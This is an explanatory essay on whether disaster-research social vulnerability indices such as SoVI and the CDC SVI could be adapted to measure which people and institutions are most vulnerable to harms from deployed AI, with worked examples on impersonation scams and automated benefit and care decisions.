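# Measuring Which Populations and Institutions Are Most Vulnerable to Harms from Deployed AI

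## Hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and how the terms apply to AI

A social vulnerability index is a composite score that ranks places or groups of people by characteristics thought to worsen the effects of a disaster. Geographers build these indices largely from census figures, such as those on poverty, age and disability, and emergency planners use them to decide where to send help first. AI systems now screen job applicants, check benefit claims and estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and their errors hurt some people much more than others. No general vulnerability index seems to exist for AI. The first step in finding out whether disaster researchers' methods could produce one is to check whether their terms apply to AI.

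Suppose two people receive the same housing benefit from the same city. An automated fraud-detection system wrongly flags both of them in the same week, and their payments stop. The first has four months' savings and a sister who is a lawyer. She loses some sleep, but she appeals and the city restores the money after ten weeks. The second has no savings, and his shifts overlap with the advice centre's opening hours. He misses the appeal deadline, falls behind on the rent and loses his flat.

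A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a river that floods. Here it is the system that issues wrong decisions. *Exposure* is the extent to which people, organisations or assets come into contact with the hazard. Both claimants are exposed, but a neighbour who never applied for the benefit is not. *Sensitivity* is how much harm an exposed person or organisation suffers when the hazard occurs. It is higher for someone who pays all their rent from the benefit than for someone who pays a tenth of it that way. *Adaptive capacity* is the means to cope with harm, recover from it or adjust to it, which here are the savings and the sister. *Vulnerability* is the broad term for the characteristics and circumstances that make exposed people more likely to suffer harm, including high sensitivity and low adaptive capacity.

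These categories overlap in practice. Savings, for example, could make the first claimant less sensitive to a missed payment or better able to cope with it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) faces the same problem in assessing how well whole countries would withstand attacks carried out with the help of advanced AI. It separates vulnerability from "coping capacity" (response and recovery straight after a shock) and "adaptive capacity" (longer-term policy), but acknowledges that vulnerability and coping capacity overlap. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues considered a cleaner definition of vulnerability, as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response, but rejected it as too hard to put into practice. Applying it to the first claimant would require knowing what would have happened to her without her sister, which nobody records.

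### From the flood to the people in its way

For much of the twentieth century, disaster researchers mostly studied physical events, such as how high a river would rise or how hard the ground would shake. From the 1970s on, a growing number of geographers argued that the size of an event is a poor guide to the loss it causes. Two earthquakes in early 2010 illustrate this. The one in Haiti had a magnitude of 7.0 and killed more than 100,000 people. The one in Chile the following month had a magnitude of 8.8, releasing several hundred times as much energy, and killed around 500. Exposure explains some of the gap, since the Haitian fault broke close to the crowded capital. But much of it is due to the buildings, because Chile had enforced a seismic code for decades and Haiti had not. That difference in turn stems from differences in wealth and government.

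PreventionWeb, a website on disaster risk reduction, lists three standard components of a risk assessment: the probability of a hazard of a certain intensity at a location, the property and infrastructure exposed to it, and how susceptible they are to damage. Flood researchers have long used a version of this called Crichton's "risk triangle", which *A Review on Flood Risk Conceptual Frameworks and Development of Hierarchical Structures* (2024) describes as a common way to estimate how flood risk varies from place to place.

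The idea reached AI safety some years ago. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives it as an equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

A driver can cut the risk from crashes by going slower (less hazard), choosing safer roads (less exposure) or wearing a seat belt (less vulnerability). The equation's last term adjusts for how well people cope with an accident or recover from it. The equation is only notional, and its multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". It has no units and no rule for weighing a doubling of vulnerability against a halving of exposure, so anyone who builds an index has to supply those rules.

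### Vulnerable in general, or vulnerable to something

Disaster researchers disagree about what vulnerability is. Susan Cutter, the geographer whose group at the University of South Carolina created the Social Vulnerability Index (SoVI), treats social vulnerability as a condition that exists in a society before any event. Poverty, old age or poor housing will make the harm worse whether the event is a hurricane or a chemical spill, so on this view one index can serve for all hazards.

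The other view is that people are vulnerable only to particular hazards. A single-storey house, for example, is a bad place to be in a flood but a fairly good one in a fire. Similarly, with AI, a retired homeowner is not at risk from software that sorts job applications but may be at considerable risk from a telephone fraudster using a cloned voice. For a recent graduate, the reverse may well be true.

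Work on AI has mostly leaned towards the second view. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, asked how vulnerable various groups are to one AI risk at a time. Gandhi and colleagues combine the two views. They propose some indicators for every risk, such as national income per head and the impartiality of public services. They then add others for each particular risk, including reliance on digital services for cyberattacks, and population health and density for chemical and biological risks. The two sets can conflict. For example, a rich country that has moved its hospitals, banks and tax office online would look less vulnerable based on its income but more vulnerable based on its reliance on digital services.

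If Cutter's view holds for AI, the census already contains much of the data needed for an index. Otherwise, each kind of AI harm needs its own index, and there will be little data for most of them. My two claimants suggest that at least some causes of vulnerability are common to different harms, because savings and legal help would also soften the effects of a wrong decision by a lender or an employer. How much the causes overlap is an empirical question.

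Sources define vulnerability differently, which causes confusion. The 2026 survey defines it as exposure *and* sensitivity, so an organisation can score as highly vulnerable just because it uses a lot of AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, also counted exposure as part of vulnerability in its 2007 report, but had separated the two by its 2012 report on extreme events. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (2023) applies the term to the AI system, as in computer security, rather than to the people the system affects. In what follows, vulnerability is a property of people and institutions and excludes exposure, except where a source includes it.

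### The climate model applied to the EU's AI Act

The IPCC's model calls hazard, exposure and vulnerability the determinants of risk. In 2021 the climate researcher Nicholas Simpson and co-authors added a fourth, *response*, for the measures that already counteract or reduce a risk. They also divided each determinant into "drivers", the particular factors that raise or lower it.

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, applied this expanded model to the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. The Act sorts AI systems into four categories of risk (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal), mainly by field of use, such as education or law enforcement. Novelli and colleagues, working from drafts of the law, thought this too crude because a system's risk depends on where it runs, whom it affects and what safeguards are in place. The same system might deserve the "high"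 label in one setting and "minimal" in another, so they wanted regulators and companies to assess risk by scenario rather than by field of use.

Their worked example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The hazard drivers include an opaque model and outdated or incomplete training data. Defendants are exposed, and legal principles such as equality and the right to a defence are exposed less directly. Vulnerability drivers include ethnicity, economic conditions, education, and judges' and lawyers' failure to understand the software well enough to doubt it. The response might be a standard for data quality, or a rule that bars the software from using postal codes, which can stand in for ethnic or social background.

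Novelli and colleagues also distinguish three ways that drivers interact. Some add up. Others compound, as when poverty and ethnicity together leave a defendant more open to a biased prediction. Others cascade, so that one sets off the next. For example, when no rules settle who is liable for an AI system's errors, the people it harms become vulnerable in several other ways.

The next step assigns a risk category. Hazard and response determine how likely the harm is, while hazard, exposure and vulnerability determine how severe it would be. A grid with five levels each of likelihood and severity then gives the category. For the two benefit claimants, with a probability of error between 20 and 40 per cent, the grid gives minimal risk for the woman, whose loss is "light", and high risk for the man, whose loss is "serious". The software and its error rate are the same in both cases, so vulnerability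 alone accounts for the difference of two categories. This is the best argument in the paper for measuring vulnerability, although the grid is a matter of judgment, and Novelli and colleagues admit that someone else might fill in its cells differently.

Finally they test whether the category is proportionate, using a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

W = (I × Wx) / (C × Wy)

Here, I is how badly the category's restrictions interfere with the good the system serves, in this case public safety, and Wx is the abstract weight of that good. C is how important it is in this case to protect a competing principle, and Wy is that principle's abstract weight. In the reoffending software example, I is 16 and the other three values are 4, which gives 64/16, or 4. On the paper's scale, anything from 1 to 4 is proportionate, so the category just passes. If C were 2 instead of 4, the result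 would be 8 and the category would fail. The result therefore depends on a number somebody chose. The paper says that its figures are there for clarity and that nobody can fix binding values for fundamental rights in advance.

The paper gives vulnerability no number of its own. Vulnerability enters through a qualitative judgment about C, and the paper only mentions that one could add a value for it. Exposure is also hard to index, because an index needs something to count. One can count defendants or claimants, but no comparable count exists for equality or the right to a defence. Novelli and colleagues built a method for arguing about single cases, and they did not gather data on any population or score one. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with Novelli among its authors, keeps the four determinants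 and moves further from measurement, towards a logic for legal conclusions that new evidence can overturn. It does point to Article 27 of the Act, where a measure would be useful. That article obliges public bodies and some companies, before they deploy a high-risk system, to assess the specific risks of harm to the groups it is likely to affect.

### Three ways for a system to be risky

In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) of the Politecnico di Milano draw directly on disaster research. They argue that separating hazard, exposure and vulnerability shows where an AI system's risk comes from and therefore where to intervene. Nobody can prevent an earthquake, so seismic safety has to reduce exposure and vulnerability, through measures such as sturdier buildings and evacuation plans. A technology can also be taken off the market.

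*AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, a companion chapter by the same three authors, gives examples. Software that manages road traffic is risky because of the hazard, since a failure can kill. Recommender systems on very large platforms (in EU law, those with more than 45 million users a month in the Union) may do little harm to any one person, but they reach a huge number of people. Other systems are risky because of who uses them. A robot companion in a care home may be a modest hazard with few users, but their frailty is reason enough for caution.

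Zanotti and colleagues classify software that courts use to predict reoffending under hazard, and argue that it is high-risk whatever the levels of exposure and vulnerability. Novelli and colleagues argue that whether a system is high-risk should depend on those levels. If Zanotti and colleagues are right about such software, a vulnerability index would not change which of these systems need strict rules. It could still show which defendants most need protection from them, which seems to me the more natural use for an index.

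The chapter also warns that estimating any of the three components requires knowing roughly what a system will be used for. Nobody knows this in advance for general-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots. According to the chapter, one can foresee that someone will trick a model into writing malware, but not attach a probability to it before the model is in wide use. The chapter calls this severe uncertainty. It affects vulnerability as much as hazard, since one cannot list the people susceptible to a misuse that nobody has thought of. This makes it hard to build a separate index for each hazard. It is less of a problem for Cutter's approach, because a lack of savings will presumably hurt people whatever the misuse turns out to be. However, a general AI index might then largely duplicate existing maps of poverty.

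In *AI-related Risks*, a lecture in Vienna, Schiaffonati (2026) extended the analysis to risks that emerge when the risks from a system's parts combine with those from the setting where people use it. The lecture is conceptual, like the rest of the Milan group's work, and the group has not produced a measured index.

### What a measured index would need

A composite index combines several indicators into a single score. An indicator is a measurable variable that stands in for something that cannot be measured directly, as the poverty rate does for a weak ability to recover. Two examples of composite indices are SoVI and the CDC SVI, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publish. Adding up indicators is easy, but showing that the total is meaningful is hard because it requires comparing the total with a record of actual harm.

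Damage claims and death certificates record the harm from floods. The nearest equivalent for AI is the AI incident, a documented event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Incident records are limited evidence because an allegation may be false and undocumented events are left out. The woman who appealed left a file at the city's benefits office, and her sister may have called a newspaper, but there may be no record of what happened to the man who lost his flat. A good index would have identified him as vulnerable beforehand, though a database of incidents might never show that the index was right.

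## How a social vulnerability index is built

SoVI and the CDC SVI both start from a table with a row for each place and a column for each census figure, such as the share of people in poverty, and reduce it to one number per place. This involves some statistics and many judgment calls, and two sensible methods can rank the same places differently.

### Choosing and standardising SoVI's variables

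Cutter, Boruff and Shirley introduced SoVI in 2003 in *Social Vulnerability to Environmental Hazards*, which scored all 3,141 US counties on data from around 1990. They started with a list, drawn from earlier disaster research, of characteristics that seemed to raise or lower vulnerability. Some can do both. Wealth, for example, helps a county recover but also means it has more to lose. The list includes rural areas because incomes there are lower and often depend on farming or fishing, but it also includes cities because crowded places are hard to evacuate.

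They collected more than 250 variables to represent these characteristics. They cut these to 85 by dropping variables that largely duplicated others, and further processing left 42. Most are percentages, amounts per person or amounts per square mile, because raw totals would make every big county look vulnerable. When a county had no figure for a variable, they entered a zero to keep the county in the analysis, although they acknowledged that this probably understated its vulnerability. The University of South Carolina's *SoVI® Recipe* (2016), a ten-step guide to building the index, recommends filling gaps with the variable's average instead.

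Income in dollars runs into the tens of thousands, while an unemployment rate cannot exceed 100, so the variables need a common scale. The recipe uses the z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the county's value, μ is the average over all counties, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the counties' values spread around that average. A county with a z-score of 2 for poverty has a poverty rate two standard deviations above the average.

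### Principal components analysis

Many of the 42 columns overlap. Counties with expensive houses also tend to have high rents and high incomes, so adding up all the columns would count wealth several times. Principal components analysis replaces the columns with a smaller number of new variables, or components, each of which is a weighted sum of the old ones. The first component is weighted to capture as much of the variation between counties as possible. Each later component captures as much as possible of what remains while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. There can be up to 42 components, but the last ones capture very little variation, so the analyst discards them.

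A common rule is to keep a component only if its eigenvalue is above 1, which means it carries more variation than a single standardised variable. Analysts also plot the eigenvalues in order and look for a sharp drop. Cutter and colleagues kept 11 components, which they called "factors". Together, these accounted for 76.4 per cent of the variance.

That percentage means that 11 numbers per county preserve about three quarters of the variation in the 42 original variables. Cutter and colleagues cite it as evidence that the method "works quite well", but it only shows that the method is good at compressing census data. It does not show how much of vulnerability the index captures, because the calculation uses no figures on deaths or damage.

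The initial components are hard to interpret because each tends to correlate moderately with many variables. The analyst therefore rotates them, usually by a procedure called varimax, so that each variable correlates strongly with one component and weakly with the others, as far as the data allow. Rotation divides the 76.4 per cent differently among the 11 components but leaves the total unchanged.

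The analyst then names each component after the variables with the highest *loadings*, meaning the strongest correlations with it. The recipe looks mainly for loadings above 0.7 or below −0.7. These were the components in 2003:

| Component | Share of variance (%) | Leading variable | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal wealth | 12.4 | Income per head | +0.87 |
| Age | 11.9 | Median age | −0.90 |
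| Density of the built environment | 11.2 | Commercial establishments per square mile | +0.98 |
| Single-sector economic dependence | 8.6 | Employment in extractive industries | +0.80 |
| Housing stock and tenancy | 7.0 | Mobile homes | −0.75 |
| Race (African American) | 6.9 | African American residents | +0.80 |
| Ethnicity (Hispanic) | 4.2 | Hispanic residents | +0.89 |
| Ethnicity (Native American) | 4.1 | Native American residents | +0.75 |
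| Race (Asian) | 3.9 | Asian residents | +0.71 |
| Occupation | 3.2 | Employment in service occupations | +0.76 |
| Infrastructure dependence | 2.9 | Employment in transport, communications and utilities | +0.77 |

### Signs and the final sum

The analyst has to decide whether a high value on each component means more or less vulnerability, because the statistics alone don't determine this. If a component makes places less vulnerable, as wealth does, the analyst multiplies it by −1. In 2003, Cutter and colleagues used the absolute value wherever the effect was ambiguous. Age was presumably one such case, since counties with many children are at one end of that component and counties with many pensioners at the other, and both groups count as vulnerable.

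The last step is to add the components. The current edition, which uses data from 2010 to 2014, has 29 variables and eight components that account for 78.1 per cent of the variance. Its formula is:

SoVI = −C1 + C2 + C3 + C4 + C5 + C6 + C7 + C8

C1 is wealth, which lowers the score, and the other seven components raise it. Cutter and colleagues weighted all the components equally because they had no defensible way to choose different weights. In 2003, wealth therefore counted as much as infrastructure dependence, although it accounted for four times as much of the variance.

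Each component gets a single sign that applies to every variable in it, sometimes with odd results. In the current edition, hospitals per head and nursing-home residents fall into the same component, which has a plus sign. More hospitals therefore make a county look more vulnerable on that component, even though the University of South Carolina's *FAQ* describes hospitals as important sources of relief after a disaster. The share of Asian residents had its own component in 2003, which raised the score, but in the current edition it belongs mostly to the wealth component, which lowers it. Critics of SoVI have since emphasized such reversals.

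The 2003 scores ran from −9.6 to 49.51, with an average of 1.54 and a standard deviation of 3.38. Manhattan ranked as the most vulnerable US county, about 14 standard deviations above the average, largely because it has so many buildings per square mile. Kalawao in Hawaii, a former leper colony with fewer than 200 residents, many of them old and poor, ranked second. The part of Montana inside Yellowstone National Park, where hardly anyone lives, ranked as the least vulnerable.

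### How the CDC SVI uses ranks

The CDC SVI does not use principal components. The CDC and the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR) created it in response to a 2006 law on preparing for pandemics and other emergencies. *A Social Vulnerability Index for Disaster Management* (Flanagan, Gregory and colleagues, 2011) describes the original version, which ranked 65,081 census tracts on 15 variables from the 2000 census. Census tracts are subdivisions of counties and have around 4,000 people each, so the map is much more detailed than SoVI's original map of counties.

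For each variable, every tract gets a percentile rank:

Percentile rank = (rank − 1) / (N − 1)

N is the number of tracts, and the least vulnerable tract has rank 1. If there are no ties, the result is the share of the other tracts that are less vulnerable on that variable, from 0 for the least vulnerable tract to 1 for the most vulnerable. Tied tracts all get the smallest of the ranks they would otherwise occupy. A variable such as income per head, where a high value means less vulnerability, has to be ranked from highest to lowest.

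The number of variables has changed over time. According to a comparison table from CDC/ATSDR, there were 15 in most editions up to 2018, but the 2010 edition had no figure for disability. The 2020 and 2022 editions have 16. They count people below 150 per cent of the poverty line instead of those below the line itself. They also omit income per head and add housing costs and lack of health insurance. The documentation for the 2022 edition groups the variables into four themes:

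- **Socioeconomic status:** poverty, unemployment, housing costs, no high-school diploma, no health insurance.
- **Household characteristics:** people aged 65 and over, people aged 17 and under, disability, single parents, limited English.
- **Racial and ethnic minority status:** one variable, the share of residents who belong to a minority.
- **Housing type and transportation:** buildings with ten or more homes, mobile homes, crowding, no vehicle, and group quarters such as dormitories and prisons.

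CDC/ATSDR add each tract's percentile ranks within a theme, then rank the tracts on that sum to get the theme score. For the overall score, they add the four theme sums and rank the tracts again.

For this last step, the 2011 paper instead added the four theme *ranks*, so each theme counted for a quarter of the total. Under that rule, minority status in the 2022 edition would count as much as all five socioeconomic variables together, rather than the sixteenth it counts for now. CDC/ATSDR's *SVI Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* says that all variables have equal weight and so do all four theme rankings. Both cannot be true of the overall score, because one theme has a single variable and the others have five each.

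A sum can also hide an extreme value. A tract where hardly anyone has a car may still get a middling score if it is average in other respects. The CDC SVI therefore gives a tract a "flag" for each variable on which it is in the top 10 per cent. In the original data, the number of flags correlated with the overall score at 0.58, so the two measures often identified different tracts as vulnerable.

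### One example, two rankings

This example uses three tracts and two variables, poverty and the share of households without a car. The table gives the percentile ranks and z-scores, with sums calculated before rounding.

| Tract | Poverty (%) | No car (%) | Percentile ranks | Sum of ranks | z-scores | Sum of z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 0 and 0 | 0 | −1.07 and −0.93 | −1.99 |
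| B | 20 | 30 | 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 | −0.27 and 1.39 | 1.12 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 1 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.34 and −0.46 | 0.87 |

For poverty, the average is 23.3 per cent and the standard deviation (treating the three tracts as the whole population) is 12.5. Tract B's z-score is (20 − 23.3) / 12.5, or −0.27. Poverty and lack of a car are uncorrelated in this example, so principal components analysis would have no correlated variables to combine, and adding the z-scores reasonably approximates SoVI's last step.

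B and C tie under percentile ranks. Both take rank 2 out of 3, which gives each a final score of (2 − 1) / (3 − 1), or 0.5. B is clearly ahead under z-scores, because z-scores preserve the sizes of the gaps between tracts, while ranks keep only their order. The gap in car ownership between B and C is 20 percentage points and the gap between C and A is only five, but each counts as one step in the ranking.

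Neither method is always better. Ranks are useful when a few places have extreme values, because no tract can score more than 1 on any variable. With ranks, Manhattan could not have scored so far above every other county because of its buildings alone. But if a tract where 30 per cent of households have no car is much harder to evacuate than one where 10 per cent have none, planners need to know the size of that difference, and ranking discards it.

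Ranks also depend on which other places are in the comparison. Suppose a tract D joins the table, with 30 per cent poverty and 3 per cent of households without a car. Nothing has changed in B or C, but D's poverty rate falls between theirs and widens the gap in rank. The sums are now 1.33 for B and 1.67 for C, so C is more vulnerable. (The z-scores still put B first, though by less.)

The same thing happens in the real index. In the 2018 edition, Fulton County, which contains most of Atlanta, scored 0.27 when CDC/ATSDR compared it only with other counties in Georgia, and it ranked as the 117th most vulnerable of the state's 159 counties. When CDC/ATSDR compared it with counties nationwide, it scored 0.53 and ranked 125th among the same 159.

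### What a score means

A CDC SVI score of 0.85 means that the index ranks a tract as more vulnerable than about 85 per cent of tracts. It does not measure residents' probability of harm or how much danger they are in. SoVI scores are also relative. The University of South Carolina warns that a county with a score of 10 is not twice as vulnerable as one with a score of 5, and recommends sorting counties into three or five broad classes for mapping.

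Relative scores cannot show whether a country is becoming safer. If every US household acquired a car and a year's savings, a tenth of tracts would still rank as the most vulnerable. CDC/ATSDR caution against comparing editions of the index because a tract's score can rise when other tracts improve, and because the variables and tract boundaries have changed.

A probability of harm would also require data on hazards, which neither index contains. In 2003, Cutter and colleagues compared SoVI with the number of presidential disaster declarations in each county during the 1990s. They found a correlation of −0.099, so the more vulnerable counties had, if anything, slightly fewer declarations. They attributed this more to where disasters struck and the politics of declaring them than to the index. That seems fair, since a poor county that no hurricane reaches will not need a declaration.

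The scores describe places rather than people. Flanagan and colleagues warned in 2011 against drawing conclusions about individuals from the characteristics of a group, a mistake known as the ecological fallacy. If the two benefit claimants whose payments stopped lived on the same street, the woman with savings and a sister who is a lawyer would have the same score as the man who lost his flat.

### Who uses the indices

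The University of South Carolina's *Applications* page lists more than a dozen state plans for reducing disaster damage that use SoVI, along with many county plans. It also lists recovery plans for particular storms, such as Hurricane Harvey in Texas. Researchers have adapted the index for Norway, Brazil, Colombia and parts of China and Portugal.

The CDC SVI is for public health officials and emergency planners, who can use it to decide where to put shelters and how much food, water and medicine to send. For some planning tasks, the composite score is less useful than the figures behind it. Flanagan, Hallisey and colleagues (2019) gave the example of an evacuation in *On the Validity of Validation*, a reply to researchers who had tested the index against losses from Hurricane Sandy. A planner has to know how many households in a tract have no vehicle and how many people need warnings in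 a language other than English. The CDC SVI's database has both numbers, which can't be read from a percentile rank. They also stressed that officials should combine the index with local knowledge.

The most ambitious official use of a social vulnerability index is the National Risk Index of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). It is close to a working version of the risk equation, with hazard and exposure combined in a single term. For each of 18 natural hazards, FEMA estimates the average yearly loss in dollars, then adjusts it upwards for social vulnerability and downwards for a community's resilience. FEMA cautions in its documentation that the tool cannot predict future outcomes.

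### Whether the US tools are still maintained

The federal tools are all still available in some form, but not all of them are up to date. CDC/ATSDR's stated policy is to update the SVI every two years, but in August 2026 the newest edition on their website was the one for 2022, released in May 2024. The agencies still maintain the data, and in January 2026 they corrected the edition for 2000. For more than three years, the published version had ranked income in the wrong direction, which also distorted the overall scores. SoVI, a university project, still relies on data from 2010 to 2014.

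The National Risk Index has changed more. In late 2025 FEMA replaced the CDC SVI with the Community Resilience Estimates, a Census Bureau product that draws on characteristics of individuals and households, such as poverty and education. *Disaster Risk* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised how FEMA made the switch. An expert group had considered the Census Bureau's estimates in 2022 and judged them unsuitable, partly because errors might make vulnerable communities look less vulnerable and vice versa. FEMA officials told the auditors that the agency switched to align better with the administration's priorities while still complying with the law.

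The switch gave more than half of US counties a different value for social vulnerability. FEMA compared the old and new values, but GAO found no evidence that it had tested how the change would affect the final risk scores. FEMA has also moved the index into its Resilience Analysis and Planning Tool, and in May 2026 officials had no plan to update it. FEMA's parent department argued that further tests of this kind were unnecessary without future updates. GAO disagreed, saying that the scores are scientific information published by the government and must meet federal quality standards whichever tool includes them.

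The U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Community Resilience Estimates and Ranking Tables by Natural Hazard Risk* (2026), released in January, are the most current of the official measures. But as with the other indices, the people most important to measure are often the hardest to count. A Census Bureau analysis carried by Newsroom America in November 2026 found that nearly four in ten tracts with high social vulnerability or low resilience to disasters also had high concentrations of people who are hard to survey.

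## Choosing indicators for harms from AI systems

SoVI and the CDC SVI score places because a flood or hurricane strikes a place and exposes everyone there. AI systems reach people through phones, bank accounts, employers and benefit programmes. Two neighbours may therefore share no AI hazard, so anyone building a vulnerability index for AI harms first has to decide whom or what to score.

### How AI hazards differ from floods

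Where people live affects their exposure to some AI harms, mostly because it determines which jurisdiction they fall under. When Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how much home care disabled people received, people on the state's programme faced a hazard wherever in Arkansas they lived, while someone with the same disability in a state without such software did not. For decisions like these, the sensible unit of analysis is the caseload of an agency or insurer. For job loss it is the occupation, since employers automate tasks, and for payment requests forged in the chief executive's name it is the organisation.

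The people most vulnerable to a system are often also the most exposed to it, because deployers choose whom it affects. Exposure and vulnerability are also linked in floods, since poor people often live on cheap land near rivers, but fraudsters target vulnerable people deliberately. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 100 would lose $1,000 on average if a fraudster called them, and the other 900 would lose $100. A fraudster who calls 100 people at random takes about $19,000, while one with a list of the 100 most susceptible people takes $100,000. Multiplying the town's average exposure by its average vulnerability gives the same score in both cases, so an index for scams needs data on individuals, or at least on narrow groups. However, fraudsters could use such data to pick their targets if it were published.

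AI systems also change faster than census figures are updated. The newest edition of the CDC SVI, for 2022, uses data collected almost entirely before ChatGPT came out in November of that year. Old figures may be adequate for measuring poverty, which changes slowly, but not for measuring exposure to chatbots or new kinds of scams. The companies that run the systems have the best data on exposure and publish little of it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, but it did not break the figure down by age, income or country.

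Finally, exposure indicators should count contact with a particular kind of failure, such as care denials that no clinician has reviewed, rather than all contact with AI. Floods do little good for the people they reach, but a chatbot that gives one person bad medical advice may help another translate a letter from the hospital. An index that counted every contact with AI would treat both as harm, and would rate someone with no access to AI as perfectly safe.

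### Impersonation scams

A fraudster who has a few seconds of someone's recorded speech and their grandmother's phone number can clone the voice, call her, describe an arrest or a car crash, and ask her to send money immediately. Other scams use a fake celebrity endorsement of an investment or a fake bank alert. These scams work only if the victim believes them, can access money, and sends it before anyone intervenes.

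Most people could be fooled by a cloned voice. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites an experiment in which listeners recognised AI-generated voices as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time, and mistook a clone for the real person about 80 per cent of the time. If nearly everyone does badly, a listening test won't separate vulnerable people from the rest. Having someone to check with may matter more. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 people aged 65 and over, who often relied on trusted relationships to detect scams. The sample is small and the participants were describing their own habits, but the finding suggests using whether an older person lives alone as an indicator, which the CDC SVI does not include.

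The CDC SVI does count people aged 65 and over, and fraud complaints show how far age can serve as an indicator. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center about all kinds of internet crime:

| Age | Complaints in 2025 | Reported losses ($ million) | Average loss per complaint ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | 67 | 2,100 |
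| 20–29 | 112,069 | 563 | 5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | 1,700 | 11,100 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | 2,957 | 17,700 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | 3,700 | 29,600 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | 7,748 | 38,500 |

More than a fifth of all complaints gave no age. About a quarter of the rest came from people aged 60 and over, close to their share of the US population. Older people therefore do not complain unusually often, but their losses are much larger.

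In 2025 the FBI also tagged 22,364 complaints as related to AI, with losses of $893 million. People aged 60 and over filed 14 per cent of these, compared with 20 per cent of all complaints, but they accounted for 39 per cent of the AI-related losses. Their average loss was about $112,000, against $28,000 for everyone else. The low share of complaints could mean that AI scams reach older people less often, or that older victims are less likely to realise that AI was involved. The FBI thinks many victims of all ages don't realise it. The bureau has no AI figures for older complainants before 2025, so there is no trend to examine.

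Fake investments caused $632 million of the AI-related losses. Scams in which the caller imitates a relative in distress get the most attention, but they cost victims a little over $5 million. An index designed around these scams would miss most of the losses.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, also collects fraud complaints. According to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), people aged 60 and over were less likely than younger adults to report losing money in 2024, after adjusting for population size. About 74 per cent of their reports described a fraud in which they lost no money. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* reports that 51 per cent of complainants aged 19 and under had lost money, compared with 21 per cent of those aged 80 and over. However, the median loss was $189 for the younger group and $1,650 for the older one.

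The effect of age also depends on the type of scam. In 2024 older adults were five times as likely as younger ones to report losing money to fake technical support, but much less likely to report losing it to investment, job or online shopping scams. A single weight for age would be wrong for at least some of these scams.

Poverty is an even worse guide to reported losses. The District of Columbia ranks first in the FBI's list of states and territories by losses per 100,000 residents, with $14.0 million, followed by California with $9.3 million. Puerto Rico, Louisiana, Kentucky and Mississippi, all poor, have the lowest figures, between $1.4 million and $2.6 million. There are exceptions, such as West Virginia, which is also poor but ranks above the middle of the list. The trade publication PYMNTS likewise found in *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* that younger, affluent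 and college-educated consumers were the most exposed to scams.

The simplest explanation is that a fraudster can only take what the victim has. Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025* notes that victims of fake bank alerts often lost all their available funds. The age pattern probably has the same cause, since baby boomers hold about 51 per cent of American wealth and millennials 11 per cent (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*).

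Dollar losses are a poor measure of harm. A retired homeowner who loses $50,000 of her $500,000 has lost far more money than a cleaner who loses $900 of his $1,000, but the cleaner can't pay his rent. Other harms barely involve money. In 2025 people under 20 made 11,316 complaints of sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of the victim, and their losses averaged about $115 each. Whoever builds a scam index has to decide whether it should predict money lost, hardship or distress, because each would rank different people as most vulnerable.

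Complaints also leave out most victims. One study that the FTC cites found that only 4.8 per cent of victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. In 2025 people aged 60 and over reported losing $3 billion to fraud, but the FTC's estimates of the true figure run from a little over $13 billion to $119.5 billion, depending on assumptions about unreported losses. Only about 46 per cent of that year's fraud reports gave an age, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026).

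Victims missing from the data are unlikely to be a random sample of all victims. In 2024, someone else, such as an adult child or a carer, filed about 16 per cent of the reports concerning people aged 80 and over. An 85-year-old with no such helper may be both more vulnerable and less likely to appear in the data.

### Automated decisions on benefits and care

An agency or insurer buys software that estimates how much care a person needs, predicts how soon a patient will recover, or flags a claim as fraudulent. If the output is wrong and nobody corrects it, the care or money stops. The person then has to find out why, appeal, and manage without it in the meantime.

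The best evidence on who is harmed comes from lawsuits and press reports. In *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools for Healthcare*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) collected 12 entries from two databases of US litigation and 19 reports of harm from a database of AI incidents, then identified which of a doctor's tasks each tool had affected. Eleven of the legal entries and 12 of the reported harms concerned clinical decisions. In all 11 of those entries and nine of those 12 harms, someone other than a doctor was using the tool, mostly state agencies and health insurers. In several cases against insurers, the software predicted how long elderly patients would need to recover, and the insurer refused further care although the patients' doctors said they needed much longer.

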